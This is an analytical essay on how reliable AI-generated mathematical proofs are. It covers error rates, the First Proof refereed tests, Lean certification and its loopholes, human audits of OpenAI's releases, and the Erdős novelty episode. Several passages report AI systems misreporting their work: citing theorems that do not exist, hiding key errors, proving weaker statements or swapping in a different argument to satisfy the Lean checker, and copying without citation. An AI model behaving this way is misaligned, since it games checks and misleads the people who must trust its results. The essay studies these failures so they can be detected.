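On these terms, releasing the batch is fairly easy to defend. For every wrong proof that takes up a week of a few specialists' time, there would be nine correct ones, some of which settle questions that people had worked on for decades. Even a wrong proof can be useful. Xie searched the manuscripts for new methods because a lemma or construction may remain valid when the argument around it fails. The work that followed OpenAI's manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem would be valuable even if the manuscript turned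 out to be wrong.

But V and L are averages and may not reflect the important cases. If fatal errors are more common in long, ambitious proofs, the results that survive will tend to be the minor ones, and V will be lower than the announcement suggested. L also depends on when someone finds the error. An error found within a day does little damage, but the same error could do serious damage if twenty papers have already used the theorem.

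The people who gain from V are often not the people who bear L. OpenAI gets most of the publicity when a proof is right. When a proof is wrong, OpenAI loses some reputation, but a graduate student who built a thesis on it may lose two years. A release can therefore pass the test overall and still leave some of the people it affects worse off.

### When readers can't tell good from bad

A more serious objection is that L isn't a fixed amount per wrong proof. If readers can't tell which manuscripts are wrong, they treat them all with the same suspicion, so each wrong one also lowers the value of the right ones.

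The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in *The Market for Lemons*, an article about used cars. Sellers know whether their car is bad (a "lemon"), but buyers don't and will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality on the market falls, so buyers offer even less and more owners of better cars stop selling. In the extreme case nobody sells anything, even though many people would trade good cars at a fair price.

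The main thing a mathematician risks by studying a manuscript is time. Suppose that studying one takes ten hours, and that a correct manuscript saves twelve hours of later work while a wrong one saves nothing. At an error rate of ten percent, the expected saving is 10.8 hours, so the manuscript is worth studying. At 17 percent, the expected saving is 9.9 hours, so a sensible mathematician ignores all 419 manuscripts without Lean proofs, including the 347 correct ones. In this example, readers go from studying every manuscript to studying none when the error rate passes 16.7 percent.

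The suspicion can also spread beyond the release. Suppose L equals V, so the batch brings a net gain of 647V − 72V, or 575V. Suppose also that the rest of AI-assisted mathematics is worth ten times as much as 719 correct manuscripts, or 7,190V. If the errors make people leave an extra 8 percent of that other work unused, the loss cancels the entire gain. Whether readers react this way is an empirical question. The calculation shows only that a small loss of trust across a large field can outweigh a big gain from one batch.

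In Akerlof's used-car market, sellers of good cars leave because nobody rewards them for quality. Similarly, if readers discount every AI-generated proof equally, a company that spends months checking its manuscripts gets no more credit than one that doesn't, so it has less reason to check. The comparison is imperfect because a car buyer may discover a bad gearbox only after paying, while anyone with enough skill and time can inspect a proof before relying on it.

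### What labels can restore

Akerlof also discussed remedies that let buyers tell good from bad, such as guarantees, brand names and licences. In mathematics, a Lean proof is close to a guarantee, an author's reputation works like a brand, and refereeing resembles a licence.

If OpenAI labels the 300 manuscripts that have Lean proofs, readers have no reason to discount them because of errors in the other 419. Reviewers can screen the rest. If screening reduces the error rate among the manuscripts that pass to 4 percent, the expected saving in the earlier example rises to 11.5 hours, and those manuscripts are again worth studying. On this view, a ten percent error rate does most of its damage when readers can't tell which results are likely to be wrong, and a company could release a very mixed batch without much harm if it clearly identified the reliable parts.

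I think this reply is mostly right, but the labels on OpenAI's release were not yet good enough to support it.

Nineteen of Xie's 38 families were labeled as having a Lean proof of the main result, but Xie had inspected two of those only in part and compiled none. Another five families had Lean proofs only for side results or supporting lemmas. The repository's catalogue missed some of the formalizations. In one family, the names in the Lean code were obfuscated, which makes it harder to judge whether the formal statements match those in the manuscripts. The *OpenAI Math Collection* gives each formalized family a single "Lean" badge, which doesn't show which of the family's manuscripts the code covers.

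Mistakes in the labels would be especially damaging. If 5 percent of the 300 formalized statements differed in some important way from the claims in the papers, 15 manuscripts would be labeled as verified even though their actual claims hadn't been. Readers who found a few of those might stop trusting the other 285.

Labels also change what people infer about the unlabeled manuscripts. OpenAI promised to add more formalizations as it obtained them. Suppose it formalizes 200 more correct manuscripts and doesn't report the attempts that failed. The remaining 219 then include all 72 wrong ones, an error rate of 33 percent. If OpenAI instead picks 200 at random and withdraws the about 34 that turn out to be wrong, the rate among the remaining 219 stays at 17 percent. Readers therefore need to know about failed formalizations as well as successful ones.

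### Who pays for the checking

Refereeing the 419 manuscripts that lack Lean proofs would take about 3,400 to 4,200 hours at eight to ten hours each, or roughly two years of full-time work. This estimate is probably too low, because some manuscripts in the release run to 170 or 200 pages, as Xie notes. Some referees spend fifty hours on a paper, and at that rate the total would be about 21,000 hours, or more than eleven years.

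If a reviewer spends nine hours on each manuscript and catches 58 of the 72 wrong proofs, finding each one takes about 65 hours of reading. Discarding the flagged manuscripts would also lose 17 right ones, or about 0.3 for each wrong one caught. Screening is therefore worthwhile if a wrong proof would otherwise do more harm than the loss of 65 hours plus 0.3V. An error in a theorem that many people will use would easily do that much harm, but if nobody will ever cite the theorem, the loss from screening may well be greater than the harm from the error.

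Refereeing an AI company's proofs can also cost more than the company spent producing them. A family contains about two manuscripts on average, and refereeing both would cost $1,600 to $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that generating a result costs $100 to $1,000.

Journals rarely pay referees, so most of this cost would fall on mathematicians and the universities that employ them. OpenAI has promised to fund events about major results, but that funding probably won't cover reading the minor manuscripts. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses the company of disregarding the norms that keep mathematics trustworthy. It also complains that mathematicians never asked for this work, and that complaint is stronger when they also have to check it. Many mathematicians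 can't referee work outside their specialty, so if only five people can check a manuscript, more money won't quickly add others.

Formalization moves much of the work of checking back to the company. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026), a post on an AI training company's blog, compares a historical estimate of 40 hours to formalize a textbook page by hand with the 17 hours OpenAI needed to verify its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The comparison is loose, because an hour of computing isn't an hour of human labour. Still, at 40 hours a page, formalizing the 62 pages on Hilbert's tenth problem by hand would take 2,480 hours, which no volunteer is likely to offer.

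People would still have to check that each formal statement matches the claim in the paper, but this can be far quicker than refereeing. One manuscript is a 199-page paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues report that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library.

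## First Proof: AI proofs marked by referees

The ten percent error rate is an assumption, but mathematicians have measured on a smaller scale how often AI proofs fail. First Proof, a project conceived by Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas, gives AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. It ran an informal round in February 2026 and a formal one in June. The scores from both rounds are already out of date, because a third round in October tested much stronger systems, but the referees' descriptions of what went wrong are still useful.

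### The first round

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas from their unreleased papers and gave anyone interested about a week to prove them. They had already tried the best public models on the lemmas. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, those models produced confident proofs of all ten, and two were correct.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model and posted attempts at all ten problems. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. The company had believed its proof for Problem 2 but changed its mind after reading First Proof's official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after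 hearing from experts, and picked the best of several attempts.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini models. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that most of the experts they consulted judged six of its proofs correct. The experts were unanimous on five of these. On Problem 8, five of seven accepted the proof, and the other two thought it incomplete. None of the seven claimed to have found an error. They all knew that some steps were sketchy, but disagreed about whether the necessary changes would count as minor revisions at a journal. The error rate for proofs like this therefore depends partly on who judges them.

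Between them, the two companies seem to have solved eight of the ten problems, all except 1 and 3. But First Proof didn't grade any solutions in this round. OpenAI relied on feedback from experts and the online discussion, while DeepMind recruited its own experts, some of whom had ties to Google. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

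### Errors per problem and errors per claim

Results like these give two error rates. *Errors per problem* is the share of attempted problems for which a system gives no correct proof, including those where it gives no answer. *Errors per claim* is the share of the proofs it offers that are incorrect. Someone deciding whether to believe a released proof needs to know the errors per claim.

The failure rate per problem and the error rate per claim are equal for a system that answers everything, such as the public models that got eight of ten wrong in February, but they can also be very different. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri (2026) reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, so it failed on 97 percent of them. But the agent wrote its proofs in Lean, so a reader of those nine would have little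 to check except whether the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI's October figure of 372 results from about 4,000 problems is also a rate per problem, not per claim.

DeepMind designed Aletheia to decline to answer when it could not find a solution, and ran two versions, A and B, on different underlying models. For Problems 1, 3, 4 and 6, each version either returned "No solution found" or ran out of time. Each produced a proof for each of the other six problems.

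| | Correct proofs | Errors per problem | Errors per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia A | 4 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 6 |
| Aletheia B | 5 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| The better proof from either version | 6 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

DeepMind headlined the result in the last row, which makes the system look better than it would have on its own, because DeepMind's researchers used their own expertise to choose the better proof. A reader who received all twelve proofs would have found three failures, or 25 percent. That is much lower than the 55 percent of attempts that ended without a correct proof, but still well above ten percent. If we agree with the two doubters on Problem 8, the failures rise to four of twelve.

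Aletheia's three failures had also passed a final AI check. In version A's proof for Problem 7, the check flagged a problem as fixable, but the revised proof still contained a fatal error. The argument used the Euler characteristic, which for a polyhedron is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. If a symmetry swaps every part of a shape with a different part, the parts come in pairs, so this number should be even. That reasoning works only if the shape is finite in a suitable sense, which the proof never established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed" and says that even a later model, GPT-5.4, would find it hard to refute precisely.

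### How First Proof marked the second round

In the second round, First Proof ran every system itself. It accepted only public models and *harnesses*, programs that call such models many times and have them check and revise their work. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

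Thirty anonymous referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The submissions carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written which proof. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the four grades:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining complaints are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: a few errors that someone can readily correct.
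- *Major revisions*: a flaw that takes significant work to address.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two count as a pass. Referees classed a gap as a minor revision if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without wanting to see the correction. The line between minor and major revisions is close to the one between repairable and fatal errors, although a proof that needs major revisions may still rest on a good idea.

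Two or three referees read each submission, and editors turned their reports into one verdict. The referees agreed on whether the proof should pass in 38 of the 39 cases whose votes *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reproduces.

Of those 39 submissions, 17 passed. Another five failed, but the systems had described them as partial, so counting them as false claims would be unfair. The error rate per claim excludes these five.

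| System | Passed | Errors per problem | Errors per claim | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 8 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 9 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | $1,014 |

Altogether, half of the claims failed (17 of 34). Technical faults had corrupted some of Momus's runs, but even without Momus, 41 percent failed (11 of 27).

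ProofCouncil's score is sometimes given as seven. Repeated errors in OpenAI's service prevented it from answering Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, ProofCouncil's main underlying model, solved that problem, and the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT, and attributed these ranges to the unclear line between minor and major revisions.

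A proof could pass even if a journal would have rejected it, because the organisers told referees to grade any correct, comprehensible proof at minor revisions or better, however bad its citations were. All three passing proofs for Problem 2 drew heavily on a paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil's proof followed that paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human who submitted such work would face a plagiarism complaint. Uncredited copying doesn't add to the error rate, but it is another reason to distrust the source.

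### What the referees noticed

The referees repeatedly saw proofs that were meticulous in the routine parts but rushed at the hardest step. The justification for the key claim would be an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the claim.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 is the crudest example. It easily deduced the required result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the geometer who had set the problem. Guth's paper contained no such theorem, and the statement ChatGPT cited was essentially the problem itself. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have seen a short, logically valid proof.

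The same system's error in Problem 5 was subtler. The problem was to determine whether an equation with random noise could have more than one long-run statistical pattern. The proof cited a result that holds "almost everywhere", which permits exceptions as long as they are negligible in total, but used it as though there were no exceptions. The system even identified this step as the key point in its write-up. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the mistake.

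Human authors also skip steps and misquote theorems, but when they write the easy parts very carefully, a referee can usually take that as a sign that they understood the hard part. In an AI proof, careful writing in the easy parts is very little evidence that the hard part is right. Scientific American reported in March that models will bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation, and Abouzaid told the magazine that some of their errors look like ones nobody who understood the words would make. An experienced referee may never think to look for such errors.

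Correct proofs were also hard to check. One referee of a flawless answer to Problem 6 complained that its technical arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult. In Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Abouzaid names the difficulty of checking as one of the round's main findings. Thirty people spent two days on 39 submissions of at most twelve pages each.

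AI checkers helped, but they accepted some wrong proofs and rejected a correct one. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model writes a proof and another criticises it. On Problem 10, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted the flawed proof seven times, while fresh critics rejected it every time. But a critic accepted the wrong proof for Problem 8, and the critics rejected a correct proof for Problem 3 at every stage. When the researchers later showed GPT-5.5 Pro the failed proof for Problem 8, it suspected the right step but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised how much was missing after seeing the human solution, which a reviewer of new mathematics would not have.

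### Stronger systems since June

In October, First Proof tested five newer systems on ten new problems, with another group of thirty referees. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil, now using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its main model, had solved nine, and that Astra on its own had solved seven at a cost of $36. At least one system solved each problem. Humanize, built on the openly available model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. Failure rates on the same problems in the same week therefore ranged from 10 to 100 percent.

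This round introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a bad proof. According to *Continual Graph Memory*, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct at 0.5 or above. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five of the ten problems and got two of the other five wrong, an error rate of 40%. Astra answered all ten and got three wrong, an error rate of 30%. Ten problems are too few to rank the two systems, but declining half of them clearly didn't make Siege's other answers reliable.

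The same paper tested a system called Ansatz on the June problems. In September it solved nine of them in full, including Problem 4, on which all four original entrants had failed. A language model graded these answers against the published solutions, so the score isn't directly comparable with the referees' verdicts. When Ansatz's agents reviewed their own intermediate results, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh AI reviewer then checked 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, but the agents rejected so few results that their review can't be relied on to determine when the system should decline to answer.

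Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone beyond problems with known answers. In August, it announced ten results from Astra on open problems, each with a proof in Lean (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

### What ten problems can show

ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten in October is very weak evidence that its error rate is ten percent. A system that fails on 40 percent of such problems would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting at least nine of ten right, and a system that fails on only 1 percent would have about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one. The result is compatible with almost any error rate between those two.

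The 34 claims in the June round provide less evidence than 34 independent claims would, because they concerned the same ten problems and three of the four systems used GPT-5.5 Pro. All four systems solved Problem 7 and all four failed on Problem 4, so the total depended heavily on the difficulty of individual problems. Comparisons between systems are also unreliable. Excluding the missing Problem 6, ProofCouncil beat ChatGPT on two problems and lost on none, but it would win both a quarter of the time if each difference were a coin toss.

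The choice of problems matters at least as much as their number. Before the June round, the organisers tried candidate problems on several public models and dropped two for which AI quickly found a route through the existing literature. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. This screening made the test harder for AI than a typical set of short lemmas would be. But every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages, and an open problem may have no proof that short. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead evaluates models on conjectures sampled at random from recent papers.

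ProofCouncil's error rate depends on what counts as an error. Before the June round, its developers gave it 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, and received expert feedback on 21 of the answers. Five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. No expert reported a false proof of the stated problem, but two other answers solved an easier problem than the one asked, which a computer check of the proofs alone would have missed. The system failed on two of its nine claims if those answers count as errors, and on none if they don't.

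## Ten results released with computer-checked proofs in August 2026

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on open problems, each with a complete proof in Lean. When it released the 722 manuscripts in October, only about 42 percent of the results had one. The August release is therefore a better place to see how computer checking affects the error rate.

One of the ten results is about triangles. If you join every pair of six points with a line and colour each line red or blue, three of the points always form a triangle of a single colour. Five points are too few to guarantee this. OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as you add colours. Other results disproved a conjecture about groups (the algebra of symmetry) and improved the limit on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space.

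According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model first found the arguments, at a total cost of roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to write the manuscripts, and finally the model translated the arguments into Lean. Each result therefore has two proofs, one in the manuscript for people to read and one in Lean for a computer to check, and the two can differ. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

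### From a claim to a certificate

Suppose a paper claims that there are infinitely many prime numbers. To check this by computer, someone first has to state it in Lean:

`theorem infinitely_many_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p`

This means that for every natural number n there is a natural number p that is larger than n and prime. The name at the start is only a label and doesn't affect the proof.

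A single wrong symbol can ruin the translation. If we replace ∧ ("and") with → ("if … then"), the statement becomes "for every n there is a p such that *if* p is larger than n, then p is prime." Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never larger than n, and in logic an if–then statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. The proof takes one line and involves no primes. Someone could use the same trick to certify a theorem called "infinitely many even primes", although 2 is the only even prime.

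The definitions can also be wrong. Functions in Lean have to return something for every input, so a library function may return a default value where a mathematician would say that an object doesn't exist. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, imagine a textbook author who defines n as the smallest natural number with a certain property, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. In one version, the property is equivalent to not being a sum of two natural numbers. But every natural number is such a sum, since n = n + 0, so neither n nor r exists. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so r equals 1 and Lean accepts the proof. A definition written for one proof deserves more suspicion than the standard definitions in Lean's main library, which have had many users who might notice such a problem.

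In the proof itself, authors can write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing step and fill it in later. They also use small programs called tactics to generate routine steps. A bug in a tactic does no harm by itself, because the kernel still checks the steps that the tactic produces.

The kernel could itself have bugs, and a bug that let it accept an invalid step would undermine everything built on that step. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that such bugs are rare, but that they tend to occur where developers never thought to test. The paper's remedy is a second, independently written checker. Another checker, nanoda, is written in a different programming language, and an invalid proof would have to exploit a bug in each checker to get past both. Lean's Kernel Arena tests checkers on both invalid and valid proofs, and ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept.

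Finally, every proof starts from axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Three of them are standard, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. But an author can add others, and could "prove" any theorem by adding it as an axiom. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also reveals any leftover `sorry`.

Lean's reference manual describes four checks of increasing strictness:

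| Check | What it catches | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | Invalid or missing steps in the theorem's own proof | The imported files, the axioms and the statement |
| List of axioms | Gaps in anything the theorem depends on, and extra assumptions | The authors of the imported files, and the statement |
| Replaying the stored proofs (lean4checker) | Code that slips an unchecked theorem past the kernel | That nobody has tampered cleverly with the files, and the statement |
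| Comparison with a trusted file (Comparator) | Code that changes what the statement means | The kernel, the comparison tool and the statement in the trusted file |

The manual recommends the last check only for high-risk cases, but it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, alongside code someone wrote to deceive. A model that keeps generating proofs until the kernel accepts one might find a loophole without anyone intending it.

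A person who wants to check a proof with Lean's *Comparator* writes the statement in a *challenge file* and leaves the proof blank. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a *solution file*. The tool checks that the statement and all the definitions behind it match in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. A user can also have nanoda check the proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended challenge files that rely only on Lean's main library, because they give everyone a clear target.

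A solver can still game a badly written challenge. Suppose the challenge asks the solver to fill in a statement and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The challenger wants "true" or "false", but the solver can fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove the equivalence in one step.

OpenAI's August release did well on the checks a computer can perform. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a review of the code by the technology company noze, found no `sorry` and no added axioms in the ten main files. The repository contains challenge files and lists twelve main theorems, so a reader can check the translation into Lean by reading twelve statements instead of a 249-page volume. But the listed review status was "agent-reviewed", which suggests that only AI systems had reviewed the formalizations at that point.

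### What happens to the error rate

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 manuscripts, and 100 of them contain a fatal error that nobody can repair. If it translates every claim faithfully, the kernel will accept at most the other 900, and the error rate among the certified results will be zero. Now suppose that, while repeatedly trying to formalize the 100 bad ones, it arrives at a weaker statement in five cases and proves that instead. Then 5 of 905 certified results are wrong, all because of their statements, and the error rate is about 0.6 percent, far below the original ten percent.

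Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems the model had failed to solve. That number matters less for Lean proofs than for October's unchecked proofs, because a failed attempt at a Lean proof can do harm only by producing a misleading statement. Having an independent expert write the statement before the model starts mostly removes that risk.

The five cases above are invented, and the real number could be much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions and theorems). Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. Meta reported that it had formalized 56 percent of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked at that book and put the share formalized accurately at zero. Brian Nugent said that in the algebraic geometry folder,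 the system had succeeded only on results already in Lean's library.

Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful. The "agent-reviewed" label on OpenAI's repository is therefore weak evidence. But volunteers can read OpenAI's twelve declarations, unlike Meta's 45,000. OpenAI also chose famous problems, which gave many specialists a reason to look at the statements.

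### When the written proof is a different proof

If the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper and Lean's kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true. The proof in the paper may still be wrong, because the Lean proof can use a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked GPT-6 Astra to turn it into Lean code. In the bad proof, they factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, but the original expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so a reader who took the Lean code as a check on the written proof would have accepted an incorrect proof.

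They attribute this to the way AI systems usually formalize a proof. The system revises its code until the kernel accepts it, and acceptance is the only test. The system can therefore succeed by repairing an error or replacing the whole argument, and if the written proof is wrong, it has to depart from that proof to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared two estimates in OpenAI's September paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with the corresponding Lean code. The first estimate limits the size of a solution and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on). The paper's version uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs m + 5. Both proofs depend on an infinite sum being finite. In the paper, the terms shrink like the inverse cube of the frequency, which is just fast enough. The Lean proof uses inverse fourth powers, which require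 the extra derivative.

In the second case, which limits an effect of the fluid's pressure, the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different bound. It involves an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity varies in space.

Bastounis and colleagues do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They picked two examples rather than sampling the paper at random, so their study doesn't show how often written and formal proofs disagree. It shows only that mismatches occur, even in one of the year's most closely watched proofs. The final theorem holds as long as its Lean statement is faithful, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's version of these estimates. But a mathematician who uses the paper's first estimate elsewhere would be relying on a lemma that the corresponding Lean theorem doesn't prove.

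They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Some texts define an object that may or may not exist, like r above, and no program can always tell whether it does. A specialist can still check whether one particular theorem means what the paper says.

Formalization can also expose mistakes in a written proof, if the people doing it report their changes. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes the formalization of a published theorem from quantum complexity theory. Because of a typographical error, the original paper required a number k to be at least md, but a later step worked only if k was at least 400md. The project corrected the condition and recorded the problem in a numbered "gap note", so readers of the original paper can see what to fix. The theorem's conclusion still holds.

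### What human readers found

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reports on the August release. The reports were on individual chapters, each of which covers one result. The audit found no confirmed error in any main result, but the reports varied a lot in depth, and three chapters had only one report each. Sienicki and Sienicki had also organised the reviews and written some of the material, so the audit was not independent.

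Chapter 8, which determines the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes in every dimension, worried the reviewers most. Neither reviewer found a mistake, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones because several steps were too compressed to check.

An earlier audit seems to have found an error. Chapter 6 is about a game for two players who share entangled quantum particles but can't communicate. If even the best players sometimes lose, their chance of winning all n rounds should shrink exponentially as n grows. Sienicki and Sienicki reported that the written proof of one lemma reversed a condition, using the probability of winning where the argument needed the probability of losing.

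The manuscript was right, so this is not an example of a certified theorem with a faulty written proof. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over the symbol for winning, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar. The auditors correctly refuted the formula without the bar, but OpenAI had not written that formula. They withdrew the criticism in August after looking at the typeset page, and kept their mistake on record.

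The episode matters for any count of errors in AI mathematics because if readers check hundreds of manuscripts with automatic tools, some of the errors they report will be their own mistakes. A correction is unlikely to reach everyone who heard the accusation.

Even ten flawless reports would be weak evidence that the model's written proofs are reliable, because ten manuscripts are a small sample, like First Proof's ten problems. The Lean proofs are much stronger evidence that the theorems are correct, because they check each one directly.

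Later research provides a further check on three of the results. Song (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, proved a stronger version of the theorem in Chapter 6. If the best players lose a single round with probability ε, their chance of winning every round now shrinks at a rate that depends on ε³ instead of ε¹³. For ε = 0.1, ε³ is a thousandth and ε¹³ is a ten-trillionth. Sienicki and Sienicki list a similar improvement to Chapter 7 and a separate disproof of the conjecture about groups in Chapter 4. That disproof gives only one pair of groups, while OpenAI claimed an infinite family, so it confirms that the conjecture is false but not OpenAI's full claim.

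### Whether correctness is enough

In November, after the announcement of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. They think a proof justifies belief because people can grasp its ideas and discuss them, so millions of lines of computer-checked code that nobody understands don't serve the purpose of a proof, even if every line is valid. Mathematicians trust one another's results in practice, but a reader of an ordinary proof can in principle check it without trusting anyone.

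Mathematicians' official definition of proof does not require understanding. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a hundred years ago: a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A Lean proof comes close to meeting this definition, while ordinary journal articles aren't written to meet it. Mathematicians could claim Hilbert's standard while working by De Toffoli and Duede's, and until recently this caused little trouble, because almost every proof they cared about came from someone who understood it.

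One reply is that a computer check settles whether a theorem is true, but understanding the proof is separate work. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had spent years on the problem in Chapter 6 and proved a weaker theorem in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, written the day after the release, Yuen (2026) presumed that the new proof was correct because it had a Lean formalization, but did not yet understand it. Yuen guessed that checking the calculations might take an afternoon, but that would still not explain why anyone would try this approach or what else it could prove.

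Yuen also complained that the manuscript dwelt on routine preparation and then introduced the crucial step without emphasis. First Proof's referees had found much the same problem. Such a paper would normally make Yuen suspect that the authors had something to hide. With a Lean proof available, the bad writing was still annoying but gave little reason to doubt the theorem.

Mathematicians did start to understand at least some of the results. Chapter 3 constructs the first known example of a group that finite permutations can't approximate. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Fournier-Facio used the same criterion to build a different kind of example, and that Kun and Thom studied the mechanism and derived more from it. Both papers appeared in August. This is good evidence that mathematicians can learn from a proof even if nobody understands it when it first appears.

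But ten important results with manuscripts attract far more attention per result than hundreds released on the same day, and most results in a large batch might never find such readers. The two tasks are also less separate than the reply suggests. If people study a flawed written proof because a valid Lean proof accompanies it, they may learn a method that doesn't work. Bastounis and colleagues warn that this would be worse than a Lean proof that nobody can read.

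De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate doesn't show a reader why a theorem is true. Their complaint is less convincing if it is about trust. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can export a proof and check it later on another machine with a different program. Few people can audit those programs, but readers no longer have to trust the company that produced the proof.

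When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the Lean version "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". This is true of the theorem as stated in Lean, so readers need not fear that a long argument hides a wrong sign or a missing case. An engineer who wants to apply the theorem still needs someone to confirm that the Lean statement matches the claim, and a specialist who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper must also check that lemma. A company can also lose the public's trust for reasons that no proof checker tests. Within days of the August release, Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported on mathematicians who objected to OpenAI's academic conduct.

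## The Erdős problems of October 2025: a false claim of novelty

In October 2025, OpenAI staff claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but other people had already published them.

Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand conjectures, ranging from minor curiosities to problems central to their fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on erdosproblems.com.

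### From "listed as open" to "unsolved"

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the episode to an evening when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's site. Problem 339 looked too easy to have stayed open so long, so Sawhney asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT pointed to an existing solution. Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

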